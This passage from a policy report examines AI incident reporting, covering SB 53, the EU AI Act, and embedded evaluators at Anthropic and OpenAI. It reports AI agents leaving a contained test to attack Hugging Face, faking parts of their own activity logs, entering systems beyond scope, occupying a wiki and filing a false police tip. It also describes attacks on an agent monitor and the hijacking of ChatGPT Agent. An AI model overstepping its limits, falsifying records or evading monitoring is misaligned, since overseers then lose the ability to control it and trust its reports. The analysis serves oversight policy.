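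The law's exclusion covers tests designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's test was measuring the models' ability to hack, though KQED says the law excludes that kind of test. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the case would depend on whether the faked logs demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" that the attack triggered mandatory disclosure under the state laws or the EU's. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence, so he may not have known about the logs.

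Officials applied a narrow law in a defensible way, which left the state with no right to a report on the best-known AI incident of the year. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the other incidents known by early September either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. A threshold this high makes compliance hard to check, because the state receives no reports whether companies ignore the law or obey it and have no qualifying incidents.

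Some of the law's supporters now want stricter rules. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. Newsom's office replied that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed.

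### Was it a serious incident under EU law?

On 31 July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In the Hugging Face case, "going public" must refer to OpenAI's own announcement, since Hugging Face had already published its account.

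These early notices are the best evidence that a reporting law made a difference in 2026. The Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers, on 2 August, so both companies had reason to stay on good terms with it. But they might have told the Commission even without the law, and lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report the attack.

The disagreement is partly about whether the attack caused any of the harms that the AI Act lists. Fischer and Presta think it did not. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches supports this view. If a court set that guidance aside, the closest listed harm would probably be serious harm to property, and whether the attack was reportable would depend on how much damage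 Hugging Face suffered. When OpenAI admitted its role, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' data.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act applied to the models, because it exempts research, testing and development. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that it was unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released.

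Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not apply to the testing phase. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company's loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

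The Commission's reading is sensible, because an agent that attacks a live company is no longer in a contained test. But a developer can cite one of the law's negotiators, who sees a gap. Regnier's condition also limits which incidents the Commission would hear about. An agent that entered an Australian portal or misled the police in Philadelphia might not affect the EU's internal market, even if the same model was about to go on sale in Europe.

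### What the AI Office has asked for

By 6 October the Commission had sent AI companies more than 30 requests for information on subjects from copyright to safety. On 9 October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. The EU's requests to the companies concerned the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's intrusions into three organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external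 evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

"Investigation" may be too strong a word, because the Commission is only known to have requested information, a preliminary step that can lead to an investigation. By late November it had asked for further details. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

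Uuk's newsletter came out on 24 November, 116 days after officials said the companies had briefed them. That is a long time for the AI Office to still be asking how many incidents there were. The first briefings may have given little detail, as Euronews' account suggests. But several incidents came to light only after July, so the number may have changed while the AI Office was asking.

OpenAI's report on the German wiki shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether the reporting duty works. The agents occupied the disused site for two months, making about 18,000 posts and passing messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

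Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Under the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied and ran from the day OpenAI's leaders found out, a report sent after 5 September was late. But The Next Web points out that nobody has shown any measurable harm from the episode, so the report may have had no deadline.

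The public needs to know the report's filing date and legal basis to tell whether OpenAI complied. The Commission may have good reasons to keep the report itself confidential, but it could publish the date without revealing trade secrets.

The AI Office also has limited means of checking what companies tell it. It has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. It took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, after US export control orders. None of the monitoring in place caught the agents on the wiki, so the Commission learned of them only after outsiders had found them.

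### Google's silence, and what investors hear

Google confirmed on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test run by an outside lab, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The model had treated the systems as within the scope of the test. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

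They do not say whether the two months ran from the event or from Google's discovery of it. Either way, the intrusion had happened by late July. Google may also have told the three companies or a regulator privately, which would make the public silence less troubling. The outside lab could also have reported the intrusion, but the EU and California laws place the duty to report on the developer, not on a firm that tests its models.

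Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so it must tell investors about matters important to them. That requirement could in principle make AI incidents public without any AI law. But an incident at a large company can harm people without affecting the company's finances enough to matter to an investor.

Securities filings also could not have revealed most of the 2026 incidents, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, and the listing will give it duties to investors as well as to AI regulators.

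### Where were the warnings lost?

A warning sign can be lost at four points. Most of the losses in 2026 happened at the two inside the company, when it did not notice the sign or did not pass it on.

| Incident | Where the warning was lost or delayed |
|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI did not notice for one to three months, then did not pass it on for 10 to 40 days |
| Police tip | Anthropic did not notice for about two months or more |
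| Visa applications | Anthropic probably did not notice the May applications, or did not fix the cause |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Anthropic probably did not notice the earliest for weeks or months |
| German wiki | OpenAI's monitoring missed it, and its leaders then kept it from the public for weeks |
| Google's three intrusions | Google did not tell the public; whether it told a regulator is unclear |
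| Hugging Face | OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents for a week; it had no clear duty to tell California, and told the EU too little |

OpenAI published what had happened in the Hugging Face case, so it wasn't hiding the attack from California's government. The legislature had decided in advance that the state did not need reports of this kind. If the threshold had covered near misses, as GovAI recommends, the emergency office would have been entitled to a report whether or not OpenAI published one.

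There is little evidence yet about whether AI regulators would understand a good report and act on it. The NRC had most of the evidence about Davis-Besse and misread it. The AI Office has not faced a comparable test, because it was still collecting the basic facts in November.

OpenAI's handling of an earlier warning may have mattered more than the week it took to identify its agents. The company has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, about two months before the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, said OpenAI seemed to have carried on with business as usual despite such red flags. If he is right, the company saw a precursor and did not act on it.

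The outside investigators could not determine whether OpenAI's managers had missed a warning, because the company limited what they could examine. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, access to records of 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI had no obligation to give them access, and their report revealed far more than any regulator had published. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation, which could examine what OpenAI knew in May.

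## What should AI oversight borrow from older industries?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's emergency office had decided in August that this attack did not require a report under SB 53. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose facts, but it is slow, and somebody has to suspect a problem first. Regulators of reactors, dams and aircraft have easier methods, and several researchers want AI regulators to copy them.

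GovAI's September brief, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The table pairs each with the gap it would fill. GovAI identified the gaps concerning near misses, investigations and shared lessons, and the other gaps come from the incidents of 2026.

| Recommendation | The gap |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | An incident can reveal a serious safety failure without causing the harm that the law requires |
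| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether EU law covers tests |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | EU law does not require them, and the voluntary ones left important questions open |
| Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face counted 17,000 automated actions without knowing whose agents were responsible |
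| Specify what data developers must preserve | OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching old records |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that a frank report will help somebody sue them |
| Require a plan to fix each failure, check that the developer carries it out, and share the lessons | EU law does not make developers routinely share what they learn |

AI regulators should check that firms carry out their plans, because regulators can miss this step. The NRC never checked whether FirstEnergy had finished improving its corrosion programme at Davis-Besse.

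### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim offer a way to compare such proposals. They studied nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then broke the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding firms accountable | NASA's scheme for pilots aims at learning |
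| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, workers, companies, outsiders, governments | Farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all report harm from pesticides |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The EU AI Act covers safety and rights in one duty |
| How far the danger has developed | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Nuclear plants report both hazards and incidents |
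| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Device makers' compulsory reports are about 90 per cent of one US medical database |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Companies with a duty to report usually have to give their names |
| What follows | Sharing, publication, an audit or action by a regulator | The NTSB investigates and publishes |

A reporting system's purpose, its threshold and whether it is compulsory all depend on each other. California wanted accountability, so it made reporting compulsory and set a high threshold. The US federal practices for AI agents are meant for learning, so they are voluntary and cover near misses. Few systems achieve both accountability and learning, so running two channels side by side may be better than using one for both.

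The case studies were chosen from industries with well-established reporting systems, so they can't show how often such systems fail or whether reporting made the industries safer. They also don't compare the costs of reporting with its benefits.

### Near misses

Most safety incidents hurt nobody. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. A regulator that hears only about harm misses most of the evidence, as California did in 2026.

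The case for near-miss reports applies well to AI, because the fault that lets an agent into a statistics website could also let it into a hospital network. But AI near misses are harder to measure. Air traffic controllers can say how many feet separated two aircraft, and the NRC can estimate the chance that a reactor's remaining safeguards would have failed. When an agent spends a night on another company's server, for example, nobody can yet estimate how close it came to causing serious harm.

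A legal threshold based on what "could have" happened would therefore leave developers wide discretion. Wei and Heim describe how firms have used such discretion. When US rules were vague about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies then stayed silent even when the thief had taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

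A list of reportable events would leave less room for argument. It might include an agent leaving its sandbox, using a password it wasn't given, or altering its own logs. The developer would have to report any of these without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

GovAI wants near-miss reports to be compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, preferred voluntary reports of serious risks and harms in its 2025 memo *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*. The federal government would collect and analyse these reports. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems are usually voluntary but could be compulsory. They find wide agreement that firms should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

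### Early notice and accurate records

Operators of US nuclear plants telephone the NRC within hours of a serious event and send a written explanation within 60 days. Wei and Heim think this sequence may also suit severe AI incidents, because officials can decide whether to respond while the developer is still investigating. Speed may matter more in AI because a developer may be running thousands of copies of the model that caused the incident, whereas a stuck valve threatens one plant.

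A nuclear plant also has one main safety regulator, but when an AI agent run from California breaks into a website in Australia, its developer may not know whom to call. Wei and Heim report that in US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate each other. They describe a better arrangement at the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. If AI developers had had a contact point like that, OpenAI would not have needed to write to a public mailbox.

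Early reports are useful only if they are accurate, and both the NRC and the European Commission can punish firms that mislead them. A physical hazard such as the boric acid at Davis-Besse cannot alter a firm's records, but an AI agent can. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity records, so even an honest developer could give a regulator a false account. An October 2026 article listed in METR's *Updates* argues that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

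A firm that expects lawsuits may intentionally write less down, which Wei and Heim say has happened in other fields. A duty of accuracy for AI companies therefore has to cover how they keep their records, as well as what they tell the regulator.

### Independent investigations

The NTSB does not regulate anyone, so it was free to blame the FAA for the collision near Reagan National Airport. The NTSB lets outside experts and the companies involved in an incident take part in its investigations. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident.

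The nearest equivalent in AI is the inquiry that METR and Redwood Research made into the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers had six days on site. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

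AI investigators can repeat an incident if the developer has kept the model and its test environment, which gives them an advantage over the NTSB, which can't repeat an aircraft crash. They can put the model back in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time. METR's proposed method, described in the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, also includes interviewing staff and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour.

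All of this needs the company's consent. OpenAI kept its safeguards and its own response out of the Hugging Face inquiry. An investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those limits. GovAI wants the law to require an independent investigation when an incident is serious enough.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month both companies signed the White House accord, in which six firms agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

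CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees got company hardware, desks and access to internal systems on 15 October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom financial regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The NRC's resident inspectors do a similar job. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluation work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

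OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It chose the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the terms in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | A non-profit research group | Four outside organisations |
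| Presence | Two at each plant, permanently | Six people | Varies: six people from Apollo for four months, Transluce for six weeks |
| Access | The plant, its records and its workers | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data, records and staff |
| Who learns the findings | The NRC, and the public through inspection reports, apart from security-related ones | The public, after narrow redactions | OpenAI, and the public in part |
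| Power to stop work | The NRC can order a shutdown | None announced | None announced |

METR has a strong position at Anthropic for an outsider working there by invitation. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, and can remove only certain kinds of material, such as customers' data, legally privileged communications and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly.

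UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access for evaluators at Anthropic, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and don't need permission.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, a commercial partner. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Gujarat experiment supports their argument, since auditors there reported far more pollution at plants that had not hired them.

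Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses small on-site teams, with only two inspectors at each plant, but those inspectors can call on more than 2,000 colleagues, and the agency can order the plant to close.

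Each assessment at OpenAI is narrower. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers, METR will study misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. NRC inspectors, by contrast, spend much of their time on that kind of question.

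Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors may talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. They must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, and they can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

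Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him. He called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company was quietly abandoning it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

The most damaging of these terms is the restriction on conversations. An assessor can ask to meet only the people it knows about, and the person who has noticed something odd may be a junior engineer on another team. The NRC, by contrast, bars employers from making settlements that would stop workers from talking to it.

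Reviewers can find faults even on short, narrow assignments. In work published on 22 October, one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It had reviewed such reports before it had staff on site, so these reviews don't necessarily show what the new access adds.

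The inspectors at Davis-Besse had broad access but did not understand the danger of boric acid. The AI evaluators understand the technology, but they don't have to report to a regulator and can't stop a training run. The European Commission could combine the inspectors' access with the evaluators' expertise, because it already has the power to appoint experts to evaluate a model. If it appointed a team like METR's, that team would answer to the Commission, and a developer could not end the arrangement when it became uncomfortable.

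Somebody would still have to pay the experts, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, look to Germany for a model. They recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed a person, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers. It became the first TÜV, a name that several German certification companies still use. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors can lose their independence through fees, shares in the company they assess or the hope of a job there. The later history of the TÜVs supports the warning, because TÜV SÜD certified the dam at Brumadinho while the mine's owner was paying it.

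### Safe harbours and self-incrimination

Companies object that a candid report can be used as evidence against them. Bonta's lawsuit makes this a real concern, whatever his sources for the 80 incidents were. Wei and Heim found that fear of liability is among the most common reasons for not reporting in other industries. In one survey, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports.

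Aviation's confidential reporting scheme for pilots and other staff is the usual model, but the railways tried to copy it and largely failed. Although NASA runs both schemes, only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined the rail one, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to join. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their staff also have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes.

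In 2024, Noam Kolt and colleagues made an early proposal for AI developers to report safety information confidentially to government and to each other. They suggested protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part, according to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a page from IAPS, an AI policy think tank. They also suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. A deposit has an advantage over a fine because nobody has to collect it after a company misbehaves.

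The objection to a safe harbour is that people harmed by an AI agent may need the evidence. One compromise would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs available to anyone entitled to demand them. The company would then lose nothing by explaining its mistakes to the regulator, and it could not shield damaging records by attaching them to a report. The safe harbour should also exclude companies that conceal incidents. Otherwise, a company could wait to report until a journalist asked about an incident and still be protected.

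### Comparing reports from different firms

AI developers have a looser version of the institute that the nuclear industry founded after Three Mile Island. It is an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share three kinds of information, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes:

- flaws that could compromise the safety or security of AI
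- attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement concentrates on national security and public safety risks, such as biological or cyber attacks. The institute found it unclear how the firms carry out the agreement or how much they use it. An incident in which an agent files a false police report might not fit any of the three categories, although other developers could learn from it.

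Public incident catalogues can't fill the gap alone. The AI Incident Database argues that companies keep repeating mistakes because nobody has kept a collective memory of them, and it credits the systematic study of accidents for aviation's safety record. But Wei and Heim note that such databases often lack industry support and the details needed to learn from a case.

A public body might do this job better than METR. METR reviewed several companies in early 2026 but tried not to invite comparisons between them, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That is understandable, since METR needs the companies' permission to do its work. A regulator with a legal right to the reports could ask why one company's agents escape more often than another's. It would also need a way to pass the answer on to other companies. The NRC knew about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse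 in 1977 but didn't warn the other plants.

### Who would read the reports?

Wider reporting duties would send more reports to agencies with few specialists. The EU's AI Office has about 125 staff to cover everything from copyright to catastrophic risk. In California, reports go to an emergency office that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and legislative analysts expected its new AI duties to cost perhaps a few million dollars a year. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, $3 million would pay for 12 specialists. By comparison, METR alone raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

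The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has shown that it can do difficult technical work. In 2025 its experts found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but when they combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The UK's AI Security Institute also tests OpenAI's systems under a voluntary agreement. Neither institute is a regulator, so other bodies hold the powers to fine a company or restrict its model.

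The Hugging Face inquiry gives a rough idea of how much work the reports would bring. If all three researchers were on site for the full six days, they spent 18 working days there. At that rate, the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit would take:

80 × 18 = 1,440 working days

That is between six and seven people working for a year on one company, not counting time for writing anything up. An agency could hire seven people, though it might struggle to find enough who could do the work and would accept a government salary. Far fewer would be enough if most of the 80 incidents were simpler than the attack on Hugging Face.

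There could be many more near misses, because automated monitors may flag every odd action by thousands of agents. Wei and Heim warn against setting thresholds so low that trivial reports overwhelm the system. In the screening example, widening the duty without adding staff reduced the number of precursors the regulator found.

The International Atomic Energy Agency limits the reports it receives by having member countries sort them first and pass on only cases with lessons for others. AI developers could similarly report listed events individually and minor ones as quarterly totals. The regulator would then need to inspect a random sample of the minor cases, because developers might misclassify a serious warning sign, as staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant did when they recorded boric acid deposits as routine maintenance.

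### Secrets and immature science

A detailed incident report can tell a criminal how to repeat the attack. Wei and Heim agree that information about security flaws is dangerous to share, and note that an AI model's unsafe behaviour is harder to remove than an ordinary software flaw. A leaked description might therefore stay useful to criminals for longer. Outside evaluators can also suffer break-ins. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

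This is a good reason to restrict who reads the full report, but a weak reason not to report at all. The affected company needs to know immediately which files the agent opened, and the regulator needs the technical record. Other developers may need only a description of the failure until everyone has fixed it.

A harder objection to answer is that AI is too immature for methods that depend on settled engineering. Nuclear engineers know what a pump is supposed to do and can test whether it does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about a model outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that adding agents introduces more sources of variation, and called the result "a mess".

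That weakness matters a great deal for certificates and safety scores, which are meant to predict how a system will behave, but less for incident reports, which record what it has already done. The NRC's precursor programme also began with records that nobody had yet turned into probabilities, and its first large study used 11 years of them.
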